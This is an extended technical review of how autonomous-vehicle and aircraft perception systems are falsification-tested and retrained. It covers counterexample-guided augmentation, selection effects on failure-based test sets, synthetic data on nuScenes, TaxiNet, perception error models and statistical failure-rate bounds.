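Two further results in the paper's appendix strengthen the case. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold, rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2 on the overlapping cars. Fremont and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 1,000 images from their general two-car program in place of the Matrix images. When they replaced 20% of these with images of overlapping cars, recall on overlapping cars rose from 82.1 ± 1.4 to 89.7 ± 1.4, a gain several times larger than either ± value. Replacing 30% raised recall only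 slightly further, to 90.1 ± 1.8. Performance on ordinary two-car scenes stayed about the same throughout.

So a detector can learn a rare kind of scene from a small share of its training set without getting worse at common ones. However, the test scenes came from the same short program and the same game as the added training scenes.

### Adding counterexamples in a loop

In the overlapping-car experiment, a person guessed which scenes would be hard. Dreossi and colleagues had a search find them in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, the 2018 paper that pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads. The method repeats these steps:

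1. Sample a scene and generate its image.
2. Run the detector and compare its boxes with the true ones.
3. If precision or recall is below 0.75, keep the image as a counterexample and record its parameters.
4. When there are enough counterexamples, add some of them to the training set and retrain.
5. Start again with the new detector.

The generator's 14 parameters set the background (one of 35), the models of up to three cars (from 36 pictures), each car's sideways position and distance, and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. For every background, a user draws a trapezoid over the area where cars may stand and sets the size of a car at its near and far edges. The generator scales each car between those two sizes.

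Dreossi and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 random images. On 750 other random images, its precision and recall were both about 98%. They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four samplers, adding half to the training set and keeping half for testing. On the test half from uniform random sampling, the original detector had a precision of 62% and a recall of 74%. On the test half from cross-entropy sampling, which moves toward the worst scenes, its precision was 37% and its recall was 49%.

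After retraining, precision and recall on the failures improved by the following number of percentage points, averaged over test sets from all the samplers:

| Images added | Precision gain | Recall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation (crops, flips, blur) | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Counterexamples, Halton sequence | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 16.1 | 6.2 |
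| Counterexamples, random with a minimum distance | 14.9 | 14.3 |

Dreossi and colleagues prefer the Halton sequence because it did well on both precision and recall, which they attribute to its more varied scenes. Cross-entropy sampling matched it on precision but gained less than half as much recall. The other differences between the samplers are only one or two points, and the paper reports averages of five experiments without spreads, so these differences don't justify a ranking.

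Every counterexample set contained 750 new scenes, while ordinary augmentation only altered old ones. The missing comparison is a detector retrained on 750 new random scenes, whether or not the original detector had failed on them. This would show how much of the gain comes from choosing failures and how much from having more scenes.

#### Error tables

Dreossi and colleagues record the failing scenes in what they call an error table, with one row for each counterexample. The columns include the sampled parameters and descriptions that people added to the pictures, such as "forest" or the colour of a car. For values without a natural order, such as these descriptions, the analysis counts which combinations appear most often. In one table of 500 counterexamples, 13 (2.6%) showed a forest road with one white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues take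 this to mean that the detector doesn't detect white cars driving away on forest roads. Supporting that conclusion also requires knowing what share of all generated scenes have this combination. If that share is also 2.6%, the combination is no harder for the detector than the average scene.

For numerical parameters, the method uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failing scenes vary most. In one table, the sideways position of a car had the largest weight in this direction (0.77), followed by brightness (0.44), contrast (0.33) and sharpness (0.28). The paper first explains that a small weight means the detector is sensitive to the parameter, but then treats the parameters with large weights as the sensitive ones. The weights alone don't justify either interpretation, since failures may be spread across the whole road because position makes no difference,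 or because the generator spreads all its cars that widely. Comparing the failing scenes with the passing ones, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The tables helped find more failures, however the weights are interpreted. Dreossi and colleagues restricted the sampler to the car models, backgrounds and parameters that the analysis identified. In 10,000 tries, it found 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling and 287 for the Halton sequence. Retraining on 250 images chosen this way gave 77% precision on a mixed set of failures, about the same as retraining on 750 counterexamples from uniform sampling.

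### The selection effect

A detector necessarily scores low on a test set made of its own failures. In the 2018 experiments, the original detector had a precision or recall below 0.75 on every image in such a set, so the drop from 98% to 62% only confirms that failures exist. The failure rate under uniform sampling, about 1%, is a better guide to how common they are.

The same construction favours any other detector. Suppose that detectors *A* and *B* each fail on 10% of scenes, and that half of these failures are on the same scenes. On a test set of *A*'s failures, the share that *B* passes is

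$$\Pr(B\text{ passes}\mid A\text{ fails})=1-\frac{\Pr(A\text{ and }B\text{ fail})}{\Pr(A\text{ fails})}=1-\frac{0.05}{0.10}=50\%$$

Suppose detectors *A* and *B* are equally good, and a test set contains only scenes on which *A* fails. *A* passes none of them, so *B* seems far better, but *A* would seem better on a test set of *B*'s failures. *B* could be *A* retrained on the same images with a different random seed. A retrained detector will therefore improve on the old failures unless it fails on every one of them again.

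The effect is visible when the loop runs for several rounds. This table gives the precision of the best detector from each round on the original test set and on failures found with each earlier detector:

| Detector | Random scenes | Failures of the original | Failures of round 1 | Failures of round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | | |
| Round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | |
| Round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
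| Round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Each detector scores well on the failures found for earlier detectors but badly on those found for itself. After one round of retraining, a new search immediately produced a set on which the detector's precision was 59.2%, so its high score on the original detector's failures did not mean that the problem was mostly solved.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied the same effect in language models. It used 18 models in turn to filter easy questions out of four test sets. The remaining questions were harder for nearly all the models, so the filtering selected for real difficulty, but they were especially hard for models built on the one that had done the filtering. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. The filtered sets contained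 more questions on which human annotators disagreed. Generated scenes can have a similar problem with labels. If a program labels a car as visible when a building hides it, a good detector will be marked wrong every time for not detecting it, and a search for failures will collect that scene.

Three results suggest that the improvement in the 2018 experiments was still partly real. The detector trained with ordinary augmentation benefited from the same selection effect but gained only about 5 points on the failures, compared with 14 to 16. Precision on random scenes, which selection doesn't affect, rose from 98.5% to 99.7% over three rounds. Failures also became harder to find. The first search round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50.

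They call this growing effort an informal measure of increasing assurance. This measure is more informative than a score on old failures because each search looks for failures in the current detector. But it covers only scenes that the simple generator can produce.

### Results on real images

In recent work, researchers train detectors on a mix of real and generated images, then test them on real photographs. Many use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and recorded by six cameras. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is a detector's average precision averaged over all object types. Most generators are learned models that edit real video, so their labels are less certain than those from a scenario program.

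The early gains partly hold for current detectors. Generated examples of rare objects and unfamiliar places can improve their performance on real images, but there is much weaker evidence that choosing those examples based on the detectors' failures helps.

Training length complicates many of the comparisons. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies usually trained a detector on synthetic images and then on real ones, for twice as many epochs as the detector trained only on real images. Doubling the epochs for the real-only detector raised its mAP from 34.5 to 38.4. Detectors trained with images from four earlier generators had scored between 35.4 and 38.1 with the same doubled training, so the synthetic images gave no improvement over training longer on real ones.

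Zeng and colleagues then tested their own generator, which inserts 3D models of objects into real video. Adding 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones raised mAP from 34.5 to 36.1 with the normal number of epochs, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 with twice as many. The second gain is very small, although they describe the method as effective at every training length. Doubling the epochs on real images alone raised mAP by 3.9 points.

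This objection doesn't apply to the experiment by Fremont and colleagues, because they replaced images instead of adding them and kept the number of training steps fixed. It may apply to the counterexample loop, because Dreossi and colleagues trained every model for 65 epochs, and the models with more images probably had more training steps.

#### Rare objects and new places

Synthetic images seem to help most where real ones are scarce. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding 20% synthetic data with rare objects raised the mAP of the detector BEVFormer on nuScenes by 2.1 points, and its score on motorcycles by 4.0. In a second test on the project's own driving data, adding synthetic A-frame signs and warning tripods raised average precision on rare categories by 3.5 points. A designer knew these objects were rare, as with the overlapping cars in the Scenic experiment.

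*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) targets a place instead of an object, using synthetic data from a digital copy of a real region. In that region, the detector DETR3D reached an mAP of 39.98 after training on real images from other regions, and 51.02 after training on those plus synthetic images. Training on real images of the region itself gave 48.83. Most of the improvement from adding synthetic images was on distant objects, with the score rising from 23.56 to 33.55 at 30 to 50 metres but only from 84.33 to 84.68 within 15 metres. A second detector, PETR, improved from 50.59 to 55.79. Training on synthetic images alone gave lower scores than the mixture, at 45.50 for DETR3D and 49.07 for PETR.

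The benefit of simulated training data can disappear when there is plenty of suitable real data. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) trained lidar detectors on simulated scans and then on the full real KITTI training set. On moderately difficult objects, eight versions of the simulated data led to 3D scores between 82.6 and 83.3, compared with 82.9 for KITTI alone. By contrast, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a large set of simulated military vehicles improved a detector that had only a few real images to learn from, and more variety in the simulated set improved it further.

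Generated objects also expose failures in newer detectors. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserts them into photographs of real streets to test models such as Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in a text prompt. On the generated objects, Grounding DINO's average precision was 19% and its average recall was 33%, both lower than on real objects, although a different summary of precision and recall showed no drop.

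#### Does it help to target the detector's own failures?

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent successor to the counterexample loop. In each round, it evaluates a detector on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, selects the 75 on which the detector does worst, and notes up to four object types that the detector handles especially poorly in each. It matches every selected scene with 16 similar clips from the training set. An agent based on a GPT-6 model then edits the clips by changing the weather or inserting objects, and a video generator turns the edited images into training videos. The detector trains on the real and synthetic data for 24 epochs, and the next round starts from its remaining weaknesses.

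| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 |
| Real, plus regenerated copies of the whole training set | 0.94 | 41.89 |
| Real, plus targeted videos, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 |
| Real, plus targeted videos, round 3 | 0.48 | 45.98 |

The gain of 6.2 points on real images is much larger than the one Zeng and colleagues found. Longer training probably doesn't explain it, because the regenerated copies added more frames and helped much less. Detection improved particularly for bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, which have the fewest labels in the training set. The regenerated copies hardly helped with motorcycles and construction vehicles, and they made bicycle detection worse.

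However, a similar selection effect applies here, because Yao and colleagues choose their targets from the same validation scenes that they use for the final score. The agent never edits those scenes, so no test image enters the training set, but it chooses which objects and weather to add based on them. Its advice from earlier rounds also draws on validation scores. Part of the 6.2 points could therefore come from fitting these 150 scenes. Scoring on the 150 separate test scenes in nuScenes would have avoided the problem.

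They also don't report what random targets would have achieved. They compare random and chosen targets only by the agent's behaviour. The agent inserted objects in 97% of episodes with chosen targets and 34% with random ones, and it added more objects each time when the targets were chosen (9.3 labelled boxes per clip instead of 6.8). The gain could come from aiming at weaknesses or from inserting many more objects, particularly rare ones.

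Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, ran the missing comparison between targeted and random generation, but for a different task, outlining camouflaged animals in photographs. They sorted 4,040 real images into 75 groups, measured how uncertain a model was about each group, and generated most of their 1,000 new training images for the most uncertain groups. Compared with spreading the new images across groups at random, this raised the score by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight training runs per method, which was below their threshold of 0.0069 for a real effect. Targeting groups by the model's true errors instead made no difference either.

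They also tried an equally uneven distribution that gave most images to the groups the model found easiest instead of the hardest. The results were no worse. A targeted training set both concentrates images on a few groups and selects which groups those are, so comparing it with a random set can't separate the two effects.

Results on camouflaged animals may not carry over to driving, and the experiment rules out only fairly large benefits; it could not have detected a gain of 0.005. Targeting may also work better when a detector fails because its training data lacks a particular object, such as a bicycle, than when the object is present but hard to see. To test whether targeting helps in driving, a study would have to add the same number of objects with and without targeting, keep the number of training steps equal, and test on real scenes not used to choose the targets. None of these driving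 studies does all three.

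## When does a perception error make the whole vehicle unsafe?

A score on still images can't show which errors endanger the vehicle, so engineers also need closed-loop tests, in which perception, controller and vehicle run together and each output affects the next image. These tests are slow, and many runs reveal nothing about perception because the camera had no influence on the outcome. Compositional falsification, which Dreossi and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the number of such runs by first identifying the conditions in which the camera could affect the outcome.

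### A perfect classifier and one that is always wrong

Their example is an emergency braking system with two sensors. Radar measures the distance to an obstacle, but only up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier, a neural network that reports whether there is a car ahead. The method has four steps:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the vehicle avoids a collision.
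2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Take the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. Search only there for images that the real classifier gets wrong.
4. Put the real classifier back and simulate the whole vehicle with those images.

The first two steps need no images, because the simulator knows whether there is a car ahead and can supply the right or wrong answer directly. If *U*⁺ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier, and *U*⁻ the set that are safe with the wrong one, the region of uncertainty is

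$$U_{\text{rou}}=U^{+}\setminus U^{-}$$

To see how much this can save, take the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier stopping-distance example (one second, then 7 metres per second squared). At a speed of *v* metres per second, the vehicle needs this many metres to stop:

$$s(v)=v+\frac{v^2}{14}$$

A vehicle with a perfect classifier reacts at once, so it is safe if it starts more than *s*(*v*) from the obstacle. If the classifier is always wrong, the vehicle reacts only when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres.

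| Speed | Stopping distance | Safe starting distance, perfect classifier | Safe starting distance, always-wrong classifier | Region of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 17.1 m | above 17.1 m | above 17.1 m | none |
| 54 km/h | 31.1 m | above 31.1 m | none | above 31.1 m |
| 72 km/h | 48.6 m | above 48.6 m | none | above 48.6 m |

The radar is enough by itself below about 53 km/h. For speeds up to 72 km/h and distances up to 60 metres, the region of uncertainty covers about 9% of the combinations, and the image search can ignore every car closer than 30 metres.

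Even inside the region, many errors are harmless. A vehicle that starts 60 metres from a car at 72 km/h covers 10 metres in half a second. If the classifier misses the car for only that half-second, the vehicle still has 50 metres and needs 48.6 to stop. If the error lasts a tenth of a second longer, the vehicle crashes. This is why the fourth step is necessary.

However, a classifier that flickers between right and wrong answers could be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway tests in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perceived scene for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. With a controller like this, a flickering classifier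 could restart the delay just as the radar takes over, while a consistently wrong one would not. Some starting conditions might then be safe with both extreme classifiers but unsafe with the real one, and the search would skip them. Dreossi and colleagues note that testers can leave out the second step and search all of *U*⁺. This avoids the problem but makes the search larger.

### AlexNet, Inception-v3 and a cow

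Dreossi and colleagues simulated starting speeds up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and distances up to 60 metres from a stationary car ahead. The requirement was that this distance always stay above zero. For the images, they placed a car on a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture.

They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 of these pictures, then interpolated between the results to predict each classifier's answer for any other picture. On 300 random pictures, the prediction was wrong 9% of the time for AlexNet and 17% for Inception-v3. It was still good enough to guide the search. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road, so the team tried dim pictures with the car in the middle, at starting points within the region of uncertainty:

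| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | safe |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | safe |

For this requirement, the robustness value is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run. A value of −24.60 therefore implies that the simulated vehicle drove through the obstacle for almost 25 metres. The value doesn't measure how violent the crash would be.

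The best evidence that the classifier caused these collisions comes from two runs that Dreossi and colleagues repeated at the same speed and starting distance, but with the car at the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it. The robustness value rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one run and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the other.

Inception-v3 made fewer errors. The sampling found an isolated error among many correct answers, but it involved a car 4.88 metres away, well within radar range, so the error did not affect the outcome.

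In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues used Udacity's driving simulator, in which the images change as the vehicle moves. A small network detected cows on the road and triggered the brakes. It was 95% accurate on its validation images. The team varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified images. In most simulations with these images, the car hit the cow, although the paper doesn't give a count. The team searched the full system directly, without first using the two extreme classifiers. Because the car had no radar as a backup, these classifiers would probably have done little to narrow the search.

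A recent method applies a similar idea while the vehicle is driving. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert hypothetical objects into the perceived scene and check whether the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, would act differently. The places where it would are the ones worth examining at high resolution:

$$Z(S)=\{x:\ \pi(S\cup\{o_x\})\neq\pi(S)\}$$

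Here *S* is the set of detected objects, π(*S*) is the planner's action, and *o*ₓ is a hypothetical object in state *x*. For a braking controller, *Z* is a corridor in front of the vehicle. The corridor gets shorter when the vehicle is already slowing down and is empty during an emergency stop, because the controller cannot brake any harder.

An emergency stop can be a mistake, so the method also re-examines the detections that justify the current action. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in about 98% of frames while processing about a quarter of the pixels. But the high-resolution detector is only a reference, and checking at high resolution doesn't help if that detector would also miss a pedestrian.

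### The orange car behind the cones

The braking system had radar as a backup, but the car in *VERIFAI*'s traffic-cone experiment had no such backup. An ordinary line detector kept the car in its lane. Only a SqueezeDet-based network's estimate of the distance to the cones could trigger the lane change around the broken-down car.

That is why the error Dreossi and colleagues found, in which the network missed the cones in front of an orange car, led directly to a crash. At 36 km/h, a car covers the 15 metres allowed for the lane change in 1.5 seconds, so noticing the cones half a second late uses up a third of that distance.

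The tested car hit a vehicle that was in plain view. Dreossi and colleagues describe a controller that reacted to cones and lane markings but not to a vehicle blocking the lane. Training the network on more orange backgrounds might fix this failure, but making the controller brake for any large obstacle would also help prevent crashes when the network misses the cones for other reasons. The paper doesn't compare failure rates for orange cars and cars of other colours, so it is unclear how often the colour alone would cause a crash.

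### TaxiNet, from failure to retraining

Researchers have tested an aircraft's perception system, diagnosed its failures and repaired it. The system, TaxiNet, is an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues, a team from Boeing and the University of California, tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing didn't initially tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to find the gaps in the training data themselves.

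#### The search for failures

Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The team also wanted to test recovery, so they let the plane start up to 8 metres to either side and gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres. It then had to stay within that distance until the end of the 30-second run.

A Scenic program placed the plane anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, at up to 30 degrees to the centreline. It varied the time from 6 am to 6 pm and used six types of cloud, with rain in a third of the runs. In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time. The plane left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

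#### Why TaxiNet failed

The team plotted the robustness value against each scene parameter. TaxiNet performed consistently badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway. The airport map shows another runway crossing there, and in the images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

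The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under a clear sky. TaxiNet did very well at noon, so too much light could not explain the 2 pm result. The researchers looked through the images and noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

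To test this explanation, they wrote a program that kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, and ran it with and without shadows. Without shadows, the large swings in afternoon performance disappeared. They could not have run this experiment at a real airport, because nobody can remove a plane's shadow without changing the sunlight.

They also repeated the failed runs with the plane's true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. With correct input, the controller met the requirement in every run, so the network's errors were responsible for the failures. This test uses the perfect classifier from compositional falsification for diagnosis. A controller that tolerated larger errors might also have prevented some of the failures, so retraining the network isn't necessarily the only remedy.

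#### Retraining the network

For retraining, the team generated new training sets of the same size as the original. They sampled one randomly from the same Scenic program and generated another with a Halton sequence. In a third, they raised the share of images from the start of the runway (0 to 400 metres) from 20% to 35%, and the share from around the intersection (1,200 to 1,600 metres) from 20% to 50%.

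| Training set | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, more images of the start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a wide range of conditions, which made performance steady across all times of day and cloud types. The random and Halton sets were about equally good at meeting the requirement, but the Halton version left the runway in 0.6% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the random version. With about 4,000 test runs, that difference is much too large to come from the choice of runs. It could still come partly from luck in training, because the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

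Training on more images of the intersection meant that the plane rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The extra training also made the plane do worse along the rest of the runway.

In the paper's appendix, Fremont and colleagues tested targeting more directly. They continued training the network that had learned from the random set for another 20 epochs, with 20% more images of one of three kinds. Before this extra training, the network met the requirement in 82% of runs. Afterward, it did so in 85% of runs with more random images, 82% with images concentrated on failures that a cross-entropy search had found, and 73% with images of the intersection.

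Many driving studies of retraining don't compare targeted images with the same number of random ones. Here the random images did better, although the 86% from the third training set suggests that targeting helps. Targeting may work better when the network trains on the chosen mixture from the start. There are no figures for the variation between training runs, so these two results aren't enough to show whether targeted images work better than random ones.

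Even the best version of TaxiNet failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### Replacing the detector with a model of its mistakes

Substituting true positions removes every perception error at once. A perception error model instead reproduces the errors that a real system tends to make. It takes the list of objects that are really there and returns the list that the vehicle would perceive, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

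$$\text{PEM}(W)\approx W+E$$

where *W* is the true list and *E* is the error. The planner receives the result directly, so the simulator doesn't have to render images or run a detector. Tests are much cheaper, and engineers can try the same errors on different planners.

Piazzoni and colleagues built their model by running the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the human labels. They divided the area around the vehicle into cells, using 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres wide. For each cell and each of four visibility levels, they estimated how likely a detected object is to stay detected, how likely a missed one is to stay missed, and how position errors are distributed.

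The two detection probabilities matter because they determine how long an object stays missing. Suppose that at each half-second step, a detected car stays detected with probability 0.95, and a missed one stays missed with probability 0.7. In the long run, the system detects the car

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.05}\approx 86\%$$

of the time, and an average gap lasts 1/0.3 = 3.3 steps, or 1.7 seconds. If each step were independent, with the same 86% detection rate, the average gap would be only 0.6 seconds. Two detectors can therefore have the same recall while one loses the car ahead for nearly three times as long.

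Piazzoni and colleagues simulated Apollo with models of three sensor setups, running each scenario 500 times. With the camera model, the vehicle came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. This never happened with the lidar model or the model that combined camera, lidar and radar. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but it put her in the wrong place, so Apollo didn't predict the collision. When the vehicle was also following another car, the same camera model led to a near miss in only 59.0% of runs, because Apollo drove more slowly.

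*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes an argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary for judging safety if the model of perception errors gets their important characteristics and probabilities right. This is plausible for errors already in the data, but an error model can't discover new causes. Piazzoni and colleagues' model takes an object's position and visibility as inputs, but not its colour or what is behind it. It could make cones disappear at the average rate but couldn't show that an orange car behind them was the cause. Similarly, an error model of TaxiNet that didn't include the time of day or cloud cover would have spread the failures caused by shadows evenly over all conditions.

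Simple error models also miss some kinds of error. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) point out in *EMPERROR* that earlier models usually alter each object separately, so they can't report the same car twice or give a whole row of parked cars similar errors, though real detectors do both. Hanselmann and colleagues trained a generative model that uses information from the whole scene and can add objects that aren't there. Overall, it imitated three modern detectors more closely than the simpler models did.

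They then searched the generative model for plausible errors that would make a learned planner choose a path into another object. With the most likely errors for the detector BEVFormer, 3.4% of planned paths led to a collision. With the worst errors the search found within three standard deviations, 6.2% did. The errors in the successful attacks were no larger than the detector's usual ones, so size alone poorly predicted danger. However, this test checked planned paths against recorded traffic and never let the planner correct itself as the scene developed.

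Error models are hard to validate because the vehicle has to behave the same with the model as with the real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a proper check would require physical tests. Comparing the model's error distribution with the real system's is easier but less convincing. Tests that insert chosen errors avoid part of this problem because they aren't meant to imitate a particular detector. For example, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds false perceptions just before the control software and measures their effect on collisions. Such tests show which errors would be dangerous but not how often a real detector makes them.

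### Current driving systems in closed loop

Many newer driving systems are trained end to end, from camera images to a planned path. They often have no list of objects between perception and planning that fully determines the path, so it is harder to replace one part and see what happens. Even so, recent closed-loop tests suggest that many failures come from planning.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA on pairs of routes. In each pair, one route had a familiar scenario and the other had the same scenario with one change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. One model, PlanT 2.0, gets the true positions of objects from the simulator, but its success rate fell from 85% on the familiar routes to 58% on the changed ones. A rule-based driver given the same kind of information succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them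 were drivable.

When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0. Perfect detection would not have helped, because PlanT had apparently learned to go around cones rather than around whatever was blocking the lane.

The benchmark also includes badly parked cars. Two models, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, often reported these cars as parked at the usual angle, whatever their real angle. TransFuser++ sometimes avoided the car anyway, but a detector test that scored the angle would still count an error. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes more generally that a vehicle in closed loop can compensate for perception errors by replanning, which a comparison of boxes with ground truth can't show.

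In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) measured how often perception was at fault in collisions. They ran the planner DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test in which another vehicle threatens to collide with the tested one. The system had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions, and they conclude that the bottleneck is planning.

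That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system detected the other vehicle in 93% of all runs, including those without a collision. Even if detection made no difference to safety, about 93% of collisions would therefore have happened with the vehicle detected. The results by scenario are more informative:

| Scenario | Collisions when detected | Collisions when missed |
|---|---|---|
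| All runs | 30% | 17% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 56% | 79% |
| Stationary vehicle | 8% | 0% |

These percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper. With oncoming vehicles, a miss made a collision more likely, although misses were rare. Overall, collisions were less common when the system missed the other vehicle, but only because most of the misses involved stationary vehicles, and none of those led to a crash. "Detected" is a loose criterion because it requires only a recall of at least 50% at distances of 5 to 35 metres, whether or not the system estimated the other vehicle's speed correctly.

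The retraining results better support their conclusion. Seyam and colleagues froze the perception part of DiffusionDrive and retrained only its planning part, using 50 generated scenes they had designed to make it crash. The collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. For a second planner, SparseDrive, it fell from 28.0% to 12.2%. About half of the collisions were therefore avoidable without improving perception. Targeting clearly mattered, since scenes designed to make SparseDrive crash reduced DiffusionDrive's rate only to 30.8%.

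Some crashes have more than one cause. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 closed-loop tests of Apollo and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 problems. In one case, Apollo didn't reliably detect a stopped car until it was about 20 metres away. The vehicle could have stopped in about 6.5 metres at full braking, but the planner's path optimisation favours a comfortable ride and prevented it from braking that hard, so it crashed. Kim and colleagues classify this as a planning error, but earlier detection might also have prevented the crash. A test that replaced only the perception system with ground truth could therefore have identified perception as the cause.

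## Can the absence of failures be proved?

A falsification search can't rule out failures, but a random sample with no failures can put a likely upper bound on how common they are, because a system that fails often is unlikely to pass thousands of independent scenes. Proofs can cover every scene in a region, but so far only for small networks and simple scenes.

### What a clean random sample guarantees

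Suppose a system passes *n* scenes drawn independently from a scenario program. If its failure probability is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure probability that the record allows at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 4,000 runs without a failure, about as many as the TaxiNet tests used, the bound *p* is 0.075%. A system that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing every run. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.12%.

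The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or how the renderer works, so it applies to systems far too large for a proof. But the bound shrinks slowly. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, or almost three years on one simulator at 30 seconds per run. Road tests would take even longer. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, it would take about 6.6 billion test kilometres to show at 5% significance that an automated vehicle has a lower rate.

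Fremont and colleagues describe a scenario program as specifying the environments in which a system should work "with high probability". A sampling bound can check this, but only if every scene is drawn from the program's distribution, regardless of earlier results. Cross-entropy search breaks this condition by design. Suppose it uses 3,900 of 4,000 runs on dusk scenes, where the early robustness values were lowest, although dusk makes up only 5% of the program's scenes. If no run fails, the other 95% of the distribution has been tested only 100 times. Even if those 100 scenes were independent draws, the upper bound on the failure rate there would be about 3%.

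The bound also fails to hold under Halton sampling, because the points follow a fixed sequence and so aren't independent. VerifAI uses a Halton sequence by default, which makes this easy to overlook. The remedy is to search first, fix the failures found, and then draw a fresh random sample.

A team can't keep repeating the test on fresh scenes until a detector passes, though. A detector with a failure probability of 0.075% has a 5% chance of passing 4,000 fresh scenes. If a team tests 20 such detectors, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

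### From the program to the road

Let *p*(*m*) be the density that the program gives to a scene *m*, *q*(*m*) the density of that scene on real roads, and *F* the set of scenes where the system fails. If no scene is more than *c* times as likely on the road as in the program, then

$$\Pr_{\text{road}}(F)=\int_F q(m)\,dm\;\le\;\int_F c\,p(m)\,dm=c\,\Pr_{\text{program}}(F)$$

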